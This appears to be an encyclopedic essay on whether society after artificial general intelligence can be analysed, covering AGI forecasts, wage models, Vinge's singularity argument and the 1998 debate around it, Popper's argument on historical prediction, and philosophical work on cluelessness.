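# Can the world after AGI be analysed? The case for silence and the case for trying

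## What it means to analyse a world after AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Most writing about AGI is about when it will arrive and whether its makers can keep it safe. A smaller literature is about the society that would follow: who would work, who would own the machines, who would govern, and what people would live on. Some thinkers hold that nobody can usefully reason about that society in advance. Others decline to try for reasons unrelated to prediction. Some opponents reply that physical limits, economic pressures and the goals of agents will still constrain such a society, and others that imagining futures can improve today's choices without predicting anything. Much of the disagreement arises because one side attacks one kind of claim while the other defends a different kind.

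### The terms

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI in almost the same way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that the American research organisation RAND published in April, but they concede that it is unclear which tasks count and how many make up "most". Language models drafted most of the review and the researchers checked and revised it, so it is best read as a synthesis of other people's work. Other definitions are stricter. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes testing for this by training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity by itself. The choice of definition matters for analysing the aftermath because a machine that does most paid work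 still leaves some for people, while one that does all of it may not.

Transformative AI is AI of any design that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who gave it this sense in 2016. Later modellers often defined it numerically, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The term describes an effect on society, whereas AGI describes an ability, so either could exist without the other. A laboratory could have an AGI that changes little because nobody outside may use it, and many narrower systems could together transform an economy without any of them being general.

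Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. They mean a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner.

A post-AGI society is the economy, politics and culture that exist once AGI is widely used. The term covers societies with or without superintelligence, so an argument that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do doesn't rule out analysing the period between AGI and superintelligence, which might last months or decades.

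### Capability, deployment, transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that people tend to treat as one date. Capability existence begins when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment begins when widely used products and workflows contain that ability. Societal transformation onset begins when AI starts to have large, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

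It is unclear how far apart the stages will be. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI system might also speed up its own deployment. The economic evidence so far suggests some gap between the stages. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that transformation depends on how well AI agents coordinate with one another as well as on their individual skills. In a note on that work, Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, observes that agents' abilities have grown exponentially while the broader economy looks almost unchanged. He expects the effect to appear in wages before it appears in employment.

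Sarma and colleagues find that most forecasting methods aim to predict capability. The dispute over post-AGI society concerns the third stage and, strictly, what follows it, since "onset" marks only the beginning. Someone could know to the month when AI will start to affect productivity figures and still have no idea who will hold power thirty years later.

The question is nonetheless no longer remote. In January 2026 Business Today (2026) reported that Google DeepMind was hiring a Chief AGI Economist to study how economies could function after AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company opened the institute as a platform for essays about a world with AGI. Google DeepMind has an obvious interest in treating its own product as imminent, but others are concerned too. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought members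 of Congress together with security experts to discuss warning signs and "no-regrets" actions. Forecasters still disagree widely about dates. Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026); in December 2025 he was still saying that it could be five to ten years away. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, thinks will make the prediction hard to score. Lee compares it with the median date of 2050 from a panel of experts and superforecasters, for systems that outdo top-tenth professionals across nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Sarma and colleagues report two dates in between: about 2033 from the forecasting platform Metaculus in early 2026, and 2047 from a large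 2023 survey of AI researchers. People also disagree about recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that nearly all forecasters expected slower progress than the last eighteen months brought, whereas Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles far shorter real-world tasks than the influential projections imply. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the world and partly because they define their terms differently. The researchers in the 2023 survey put machines that outperform people at every task at 2047 and the "full automation of labour" at 2116.

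### One question in five forms

People who write about whether humans will still earn wages after AGI make at least five kinds of claim, not only predictions, and each kind can be wrong in a different way. The sentences in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | The wage question in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional forecast | Something will happen, usually by a date or with a probability | By 2070 fewer than one adult in five will live mainly on wages. |
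| Conditional forecast | Something will happen if stated conditions hold | If AGI can replace people in every job, and capital and technology stay as they are, wages will fall. |
| Constraint | Some futures cannot occur; the claim is silent on which of the rest will | No employer will for long pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. |
| End-state claim | A process finishes in a certain place; the claim is silent on the route | Wages will settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the work. |
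| Scenario | One possible future hangs together, and planners can prepare for it or test plans against it; nobody need think it the likeliest | Suppose most households live on state transfers in 2045. Do the pension funds survive? |

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* contains a conditional forecast in its plainest form. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, starts from a textbook model in which output depends on technology *A*, capital *K* and labour *L*:

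Y = A · K^b · L^a, with *a* and *b* between 0 and 1.

In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a · A · K^b · L^(a−1). Since *a* − 1 is negative, a larger supply of labour means a lower wage. If AGI can fully stand in for human workers, deploying it on a large scale amounts to an enormous increase in *L*. With *a* = 0.6, for example, and *A* and *K* fixed, multiplying *L* by 100 cuts the wage to 100^(−0.4), or about 16 per cent of its old level. But *A* and *K* might change too. A rise in *A* of a little over sixfold would cancel the fall, as would a hundredfold rise in capital if *b* is 0.4. The model can be used to calculate how much *A* or *K* would have to grow to keep wages at their old level, but it isn't enough on its own to show that wages will collapse.

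In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models where the economy ends up after AGI. He assumes that AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, which is a stronger assumption than most of it. As computing power expands in his model, every task that growth depends on is automated, though people may still do some inessential work. Wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to do the same work, which is what those resources could have earned in their next best use. This result alone does not determine whether workers have thirty good years or three terrible ones before wages converge.

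By similar reasoning, an employer who can buy identical work from a machine has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs, so that cost becomes a ceiling on the wage. This constraint rules out some futures but leaves many others open. People might work for a little less than the machines cost, or stop working and live on rents or on taxes levied on the machines' owners. The ceiling holds only where buyers do not care who did the work and the law lets them switch to machines.

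For a scenario there is *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that assesses twenty-four labour, welfare and tax policies against conditions ranging from mild shocks to a theoretical "post-labour asymptote". It recommends starting from a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a threshold. Nobody has to know which shock will come in order to learn something from the exercise. (What one learns here depends on an automated, multi-agent method of evaluation, and a reader who distrusts the agents' economics should distrust the ranking too.)

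A critic might object that no one can date social changes half a century ahead. This is a serious objection to the claim about 2070, but it doesn't affect Restrepo's result, which has no date. Another critic might expect people to go on wanting human nurses, priests and footballers. This challenges the condition in Epoch AI's forecast. If the condition isn't met, the forecast doesn't apply, but it isn't false either. The objection also widens the exception to the ceiling. It doesn't affect the scenario, because a finance ministry can sensibly ask whether pensions would survive mass job loss without believing that mass job loss is coming. A scenario fails if it omits the future that arrives or is too vague to test any plan. An economist who fully accepts the end state may still object that it leaves out the transition, which people have to live through.

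A few objections apply to all five claims in the table. For example, every claim assumes there will be prices, and people or institutions that own things and pay for them. Someone who thinks superintelligence would eliminate those categories is objecting to the vocabulary, so rephrasing the claim will not answer the objection. But this thesis is much stronger than "forecasts are usually wrong", and evidence that forecasts are usually wrong does not support it.

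### Four complaints

People who would rather not discuss post-AGI society give reasons of at least four kinds, often in the same breath.

One claim is that a society after AGI is unknowable in principle, so that no amount of data or ingenuity available beforehand would help. In its strict form, this claim would be refuted by a single well-founded constraint on such a society. Genewein and colleagues write that "the future is unpredictable", but their report also holds that superintelligence remains subject to physical and computational limits. These statements are consistent, because people can know that certain things will not happen without being able to forecast what will. The report sketches a few forms that societies of superintelligences might take, including a vast collective of near-identical agents and a market of specialists. It then leaves the subject to others, which is a decision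 about scope rather than a claim that such societies are unknowable.

The complaint that forecasts are unreliable is more modest and easier to check. It concerns track records, which vary by method and subject and can improve. Economists are poor at predicting recessions, but hardly anyone concludes that recessions are impossible to understand. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts about AGI itself to calibrate against, so critics and defenders must both argue from track records in other fields or on shorter-term questions. The complaint applies most strongly to unconditional forecasts, but it can also apply to a conditional forecast if the models behind it have done badly elsewhere.

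Another objection is that knowing what the world will be like after AGI would not help anyone act. Astronomers are confident that the Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years, but nobody plans around it. A true account of life after AGI might be just as little help, either because nothing done now would alter the outcome or because nobody can tell which acts would improve it. Sarma and colleagues raise a version of this objection against ordinary forecasts. An official who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They suggest asking conditional questions and using forecasts as material for scenarios. Where that works, the problem was the form of the claim rather than its subject.

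The last complaint is that talking about a post-AGI society does harm, for instance by distracting from present injuries or by making an outcome seem inevitable. Such talk can do harm and still be true, as when an accurate remark about a shaky bank starts the run that ruins it. At least one prominent forecaster does speak partly for effect. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. But this complaint is hard to reconcile with the previous one, that claims about a post-AGI society are idle. A critic who makes both has to explain why such claims can lead governments to make worse decisions but never better ones.

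## The claim that the future beyond superintelligence is unknowable

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, did more than anyone else to spread the idea that people cannot know what will follow superintelligence. He outlined it in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* (listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*) and made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He wrote that essay for a symposium in Ohio, co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, where he was one of four keynote speakers. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the symposium was about the science needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Vinge, however, thought that foresight might fail within a few decades.

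### Vinge's argument

The argument begins with Vinge's forecast that technology would produce minds more intelligent than any human's, through AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

He then argued that progress would speed up. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which works by trial and error on real creatures. Humans can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a similar jump. They could also design better minds, with each generation arriving sooner than the one before. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Good still treated the machine as an invention for people to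 use, but Vinge thought he had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that the machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge argued that people would have to discard their old models of how the world works once superintelligence arrived, and he called that point the Singularity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he explained that he took the word from mathematics, where some regularity breaks down at a singularity, and from physics, where the rules change. The term does not imply that anything becomes infinite.

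The last step concerns comprehension. Vinge wrote that the new era would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from "the lower animals". The goldfish comparison that people associate with this argument comes from outside the 1993 essay. For instance, in a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He told *Reason* magazine that later events are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

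A mind that was only faster than ours would not be so hard to understand. Vinge called a human-like mind on fast hardware "weakly superhuman", and he thought the more important case was "strong superhumanity", a difference in kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed would still have no human insights after a thousand years. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought our ideas of good and evil would not fit such beings, because those ideas assume separate and lasting minds.

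Vinge also reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their most extreme inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to beings other than humans. This evidence is interesting but not strong. Vinge does not say how many writers he meant, and novelists need characters whom readers can follow, which is harder than knowing something true about a society. An economist, for example, can describe how a firm will respond to a tax without being able to write its directors' conversation.

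Chess offers a better argument for the last step than the goldfish does. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue. A mind that outthinks people must therefore make some choices that they cannot foresee, and if such minds run a society, those choices will determine much of its history. But a weak player can still predict that he will lose to Deep Blue, even if he cannot predict any of its moves.

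### Yudkowsky's version

In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, reached the same conclusion for a different reason, though he has since disowned much of what he wrote in those years. He argued that people who picture life after the Singularity take today's world, change a few things, and fill in the rest with default assumptions based on norms that people have observed. He traced the causes of those norms back to evolution, the physics of large objects, and game theory as it applies to mortals, and held that none of these would survive the Singularity.

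Yudkowsky argued that superintelligent design would override whatever evolution had produced. The physics of everyday objects would disappear too, because it is wasteful. A basketball in flight uses an astronomical amount of potential computing power to trace one simple curve, and a superintelligence would put the matter to better use. He mostly asked questions about game theory, such as whether there would still be conflicting goals, scarce resources, or more than one agent. He proposed that anyone who wanted to argue about life after the Singularity should ask whether they could program the argument into an AI that started with no assumptions.

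Yudkowsky's argument is more useful than Vinge's analogy because it identifies what would have to fail, but it proves less than he thought. His basketball example relies on there being a fact about how much computation a lump of matter can do, so he assumed that fundamental physics would stay the same while everyday objects disappeared. The questions about game theory are real, but each has a possible answer that would leave game theory in place. If several agents want the same limited resources, for instance, they will have reason to bargain or fight. His argument can still be used to check what a claim assumes. The wage ceiling from the previous section, for example, assumes several buyers and sellers with something to gain, so anyone who applies it to a world of superintelligences has to explain why such buyers and sellers would still exist.

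Yudkowsky did not keep to his own rule. In the same piece, he made the strong prediction that superintelligent beings would be better at working out what is good and more likely to act on it.

### The 1998 exchange

Yudkowsky's piece was one of the comments in a debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, and thirteen did. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks in September everyone argued on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Vinge noticed that most people he had talked to before doubted that anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind, whereas Hanson's commentators mostly doubted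 that superhumans would be unknowable.

Several of them tried to define the word more precisely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ideas that Vinge had combined: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will appear, and that the world afterwards is unpredictable. The first two could be true even if the third is false. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition. He pointed out that it is a strong claim, because it means both that we don't know much about that world and that no one could come to know more.

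He also distinguished predicting a world from grasping what it would be like to live there. Someone who knew that superintelligences would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible would know something important about the future but have no idea what the pleasures felt like. Posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, yet we might still predict much of their behaviour. The example of opera and the flatworm illustrates a failure to grasp, which does not imply the failure to predict that Vinge's argument requires.

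The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed that "unknowable" should mean "unpredictable". Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but the election was still predictable, because people had good grounds for thinking a Clinton victory much more likely. On this view, a future is unpredictable only if we must treat all the possibilities as equally probable. That is a very demanding standard for Vinge to meet, and it is not even clear what meeting it would involve, since the probabilities depend on how finely one divides the possibilities.

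Nielsen then argued that Vinge's conception needs three separate hypotheses. The first is that AI will come to dominate every area in which human superiority has mattered. The second is that this dominance would make prediction past that point impossible. The third is that technology will be able to do anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict is pointless. Nielsen doubted the first because very intelligent beings may be unwilling or unable to rule, and he gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Dominance also depends on what one counts, since either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant form of life on Earth. If AI dominated only some areas, the rest of human life might remain somewhat predictable, as it is now. He thought the other two hypotheses too pessimistic, because physics and computer science already show that some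 things will stay impossible for any machine.

Nielsen was less confident about society. He conceded that limits of that kind are arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure whether anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop. Forecasting institutions is already hard in today's society. His uncertainty about institutions matters more for post-AGI society than his successes do, because we can infer very little about who will own computers from knowing what they can't calculate.

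### Whether people are like goldfish

Hanson objected to the analogy because it assumes that minds stand in a single line from stupid to clever and that none can understand another much further along. He thought this ignored what the sciences of mind have found. He argued that we differ from goldfish because we have general language and can reason abstractly, which goldfish apparently cannot do at all. Once creatures can represent almost any claim, the remaining differences between them are in what they know and how much they can handle at once. Groups can handle more than individuals can, and a large organisation can function even though no single person understands everything its members know. Hanson therefore did not expect a point beyond which we could suddenly foresee nothing. He wrote that our view of the future fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always has.

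Damien Sullivan, another contributor, made the same point with computers. An old machine with little memory differs from a powerful new one in what it can do in practice, but both differ far more from a wristwatch. He saw no reason to think any being is as far beyond us as a computer is beyond a watch.

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to this, but Sullivan's own comparison provides one. Sullivan allowed that some ideas might be too big for our memories to hold. A person with enough paper and enough centuries could work through any computer program by hand, but that doesn't help someone who needs to know within days what the program will do. Hanson's argument has another gap. He granted that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has developed yet, but he expected that someone could explain them to us. His argument shows that people would not be shut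 out of understanding forever, but not that they have the concepts now. A thirteenth-century merchant could have learned what a central bank does if there had been anyone to teach him, but there was not, so he could not have forecast a change in interest rates by one.

The cryptographer Hal Finney instead accepted the analogy. In the post that opens the selection from the list by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he observed that insects can predict people to some extent. A butterfly's instincts amount to a crude model in which a person is a large animal and possibly a threat, so it flies away, often rightly. Lice and cockroaches thrive by living with us. Even if superintelligences are to us as we are to insects, we might still predict the few things about them that our models can represent.

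However, natural selection fitted the insects' models over a very large number of generations, as insects with the wrong instincts died. People would be meeting superintelligence for the first time. The dodo also had a model of large animals that worked on an island with no predators, but it did not flee from the sailors who landed there. Finney's argument defeats the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one, but it gives much less reason to trust the particular predictions that people now make.

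### What the claim costs

Bostrom pointed out that if knowledge of the world after the Singularity is impossible, nobody has any reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody can tell what any present act will lead to. Vinge had not drawn that conclusion. He wrote in his 1993 essay that people are free to set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, although he admitted that it might be unclear which push was right. On the strict version of his claim, it could never be clear. The strict version could still be true despite this depressing consequence, but someone who holds it cannot consistently recommend one way of building superintelligence over another on the grounds that it would lead to a better world.

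Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist, had complained that discussion stopped whenever people said that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity, just as it stops when a religious believer says that something is the will of God. He thought this encouraged a feeling of helplessness. Hanson quoted the remark, added that some of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked people who attempted any analysis, and asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

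Vinge did not quite do so, but he gave them no support either. He replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition turned out to be gradual, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". A gradual transition, or "soft takeoff", would take years, giving people time to act on what they had worked out. But in his 2005 talk he described a "hard takeoff", which might be over in less than a hundred hours, as quite possibly beyond any rational planning.

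### What Vinge kept and what he gave up

In his replies Vinge made a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and harder to know about. He said his intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, close to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. He could imagine a superhuman whose conscious decisions were not much deeper than a person's, and whose advantage was extraordinarily good intuition produced by a vast amount of underlying processing.

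This nearly ended the dispute. In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September (Hanson, 1998), Hanson wrote that he was "mostly satisfied" that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. He had little objection to Vinge's phrase "qualitatively less understandable". Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge was radical because he expected as much change within a few years.

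So the argument moved to speed. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while human brains ran at the same speed, and that it hardly accelerated during the twentieth century, when computers became vastly faster. Finney answered that computers might have no visible effect until they supplied a large share of the world's thinking. That may be true, but then the historical record cannot confirm Vinge's premise. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the idea of machines quickly improving themselves far beyond human intelligence rests on assumptions about growth that its leading defenders have not adequately supported.

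Speed matters here because slow change gives people time to revise their models. The roboticist Hans Moravec told Vinge in 1982 that he would not call the transition a singularity, because he intended to "ride that curve", getting smarter along with the machines, and expected to follow what was happening. Vinge agreed that his claim might be moot for people who were themselves becoming more intelligent, but he doubted that they would still be the same people. Similarly, it would be odd to say that an embryo growing into a child was merely following events. Moravec's answer is a good one for people who go through the transition, but it is less useful to somebody today who wants to know how it ends.

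On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two points in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998): superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for another few years, and the resulting progress would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He considered everything else about the post-human world open and liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no grounds for doing so. Hanson gave up the argument, concluding that Vinge was saying only that big changes would come with superhumans and would not defend his views on how soon or how fast.

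Vinge never settled on one wording. In a 1995 Wired interview, which Kelly (2010) reproduces in *Singular Visionary*, he had said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". A few years after the exchange, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. By 2005 he called it "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". In the notes for *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he asked whether we know any more about that world than we used to and answered "no". When pressed, he defended the milder claim, so readers who cite him for the stronger one are relying on the statements he argued for least.

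### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more rigorous argument that does not depend on superintelligence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he set out to refute the view that social science can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
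3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that does for history what theoretical physics does for nature.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Popper argued that nothing can predict its own future discoveries, because working out today what one will discover tomorrow means discovering it today. A scholar who predicted the theory of natural selection in any detail in 1700 would have discovered it then. Popper held that this also applies to a whole society of scientists and to a calculating machine. If he is right, a superintelligence could not foresee its own later discoveries either, and would be in the same position as we are when trying to predict its more distant future.

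The premise is convincing about the content of discoveries but much weaker about their effects. For decades the semiconductor industry forecast how many components would fit on a chip without knowing which inventions would make those numbers possible. The step from the second premise to the third also holds only where history depends on new knowledge, as Popper said. A demographer in 2000 could estimate how many people would be 50 in 2050, because they had all been born. A similar estimate for people aged 120 might be wrong if someone discovered a cure for ageing.

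Popper said that his argument still allowed researchers to test economic and other social theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. Epoch AI's wage forecasts are conditional in this way. Popper also thought that social science could find constraints, meaning laws about what cannot be done, much as nobody can carry water in a sieve. One of his examples was that full employment is impossible without inflation. Economists have argued about that claim ever since, which shows that such constraints can be stated but also that it is easy to be too sure of them. Popper valued conditional predictions because researchers could check them, but nobody can yet check one against an economy with AGI.

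His argument applied to the scholar in 1700 as much as it applies to anyone now, so on its own it implies Hanson's fog rather than a wall. It also supports Vinge's milder claim, because if superintelligences produce knowledge much faster than people do, more of history will depend on discoveries that nobody has yet made, and less of it will be predictable.

### What is left of the strong claim

If the strong claim is that nothing can be known about a world with superintelligence, it is false, as Vinge's own writing helps to show. In the same 2010 notes in which he answered "no", he suggested that whatever lives after the Singularity should welcome ordinary humans, because disasters can happen to any being and people would make a good all-purpose backup. He was inferring what superhumans have reason to want from a constraint they face. The inference may well be bad, since a superintelligence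 might find a backup that needs fewer resources, but anyone who makes that objection is also reasoning about a world with superintelligence.

A narrower version of the claim holds. People cannot predict the particular discoveries and decisions of minds that outthink them, and they cannot assume that a regularity in human society will persist when they don't know what sustains it. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to describe the constitution or family life of 2090, but much less of a problem for claims that depend only on scarcity or the laws of physics. The claim is also weaker for the period between AGI and superintelligence. That period is part of the run-up to the Singularity, which Vinge thought in 2010 was a more tractable subject than the aftermath.

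The hardest part of the claim to answer is that forecasters may lack the concepts they need. They can allow for an unknown discovery by making their forecasts less certain. It is harder to allow for an institution that nobody has thought of, because forecasters don't know which existing categories it will replace. People now ask about life after AGI in terms of wages, ownership and government. Those terms may remain useful for a long time, but no argument from 1998 shows that they will.

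## The claim that such analysis cannot guide decisions now

Someone who accepts that we can know a few things about a post-AGI society may still doubt that this knowledge is useful today. Bostrom pointed out that total unpredictability would remove any reason to steer, but partial knowledge can be useless too. A finance minister might be certain that the cost of machines will cap wages and still have no idea whether taxing data centres now would leave workers better off in 2060. Philosophers call this cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds to judge which of two acts has the better total consequences. They developed most of the arguments about it using examples unrelated to AI.

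### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used cluelessness to attack consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out his argument. Many acts affect which people come to exist. Those people then act and have children, so the effects keep spreading and nobody can trace them. The foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. If the total decides whether an act was right, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly. Lenman applied this to Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which changed who would later exist. A consequentialist would have to admit that we can barely tell whether that decision was wrong. We obviously can tell, so Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false.

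The problem affects non-consequentialists too. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves observes that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. She imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both people's journeys, and they delay or hurry others by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

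Greaves argues that such effects do not shrink with time, because the number of people whose identity the act changes will grow from one generation to the next. We also cannot rely on the good and bad effects to cancel, because the sum of many random effects drifts away from zero. A walker who tosses a coin to decide between a step left and a step right will end up on average about 80 steps from where she began after 10,000 tosses, and about 800 after a million. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident about which of two acts will in fact turn out better.

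But people can still choose by expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. Any story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra dictator in the next century has an equally plausible counterpart in which leaving her at the kerb does. We should give the two stories equal probability, so they cancel out. Greaves calls cases like this "simple" cluelessness and thinks they pose no real problem.

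Greaves's answer relies on a Principle of Indifference, under which people should give two possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours neither. Lenman rejected that principle, and in its unrestricted form it does lead to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of one half, since the cover is either red or not red. The same person could also list ten colours and give red one tenth. Greaves concedes that nobody has found exactly the right restriction, but she argues that some version of the principle must be true because medical statistics depends on one.

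Others have answered Lenman without relying so heavily on the principle. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace a particular act's effects. An essay that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, holds that high stakes we cannot see do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. They also consider ignoring any effect that depends on another person's free choice or on a coincidence. That would shrink the problem, but it would be a strange rule for AI policy, since nearly everything a government does now about AGI will affect the distant future through other people's choices.

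Greaves thinks the harder cases are "complex" ones, in which there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act will tend to be much better than those of another, reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. Her example is a charity that hands out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent, but not the effects on population when more children live for another sixty years, have children themselves and alter how many children their neighbours have. These effects may be larger than the benefit counted, and serious people disagree about whether a larger population is good or bad. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so indifference doesn't help, and the fact that the arguments are inconclusive does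 not oblige anyone to give each side a 50 per cent chance of being right.

Many decisions about AGI look like this. A government may have to decide whether to let companies publish their most powerful models for anyone to download and modify. Publication might prevent one firm or state from dominating everyone else, but it might also give a weapon to anyone who wants one. Both effects are plausible, and they work through different mechanisms.

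Greaves suggests that a person in such a case should hold a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. The person is clueless when some estimates favour one act and others favour another. But Greaves is much less confident about complex cluelessness than about the simple kind. Going to war, choosing a degree and having children all meet her three conditions, yet most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. Perhaps nervous donors are overreacting, or perhaps the three conditions do not capture what bothers them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

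The comparison with everyday life is only partly reassuring. A student who picks the wrong degree usually finds out and can often switch, but people who get the rules for AGI wrong may not find out in time, and the mistake may be much harder to undo.

### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

In a series of essays in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni made the idea of cluelessness much more general. He began from what he calls unawareness. When we try to improve the whole future, some outcomes of our acts have never occurred to anyone, and we picture the rest too vaguely to say how good they would be. This differs from the ordinary uncertainty of a gambler, who doesn't know how a die will land but knows every possible result and what she would win or lose on each.

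In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) reduces the argument to three premises about impartial altruists, who give weight to everyone's welfare, however distant. The normative premise is that to have an impartial reason to prefer one act to another, they need grounds to think that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would assign it a higher expected value. The conceptual premise is that if their picture of the consequences is coarse enough, they cannot say how that idealised self would compare the two acts. The empirical premise is that their picture is that coarse for every pair of acts. It follows that they have no impartial reason to prefer any act to any other.

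His 2025 essays apply this to research on keeping advanced AI under human control, which many people would expect to do some good. Such research might make companies complacent, draw researchers away from better projects, or affect a race between states that ends in war. Even if it works, its value depends on whether a universe settled by humans would be better than one settled by AI systems, and human values vary so widely that the answer is not obvious.

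Several replies dispute the empirical premise. The philosopher William MacAskill and others hold that people should treat the unknown effects as cancelling in expectation, since nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that each newly discovered consideration changes what we should expect of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. One reader, Robi Rahman, replied that this was great news, because people could then correct their estimates in the direction the discovery indicated. DiGiovanni said that the information points in several directions and that we have no information about how to combine them.

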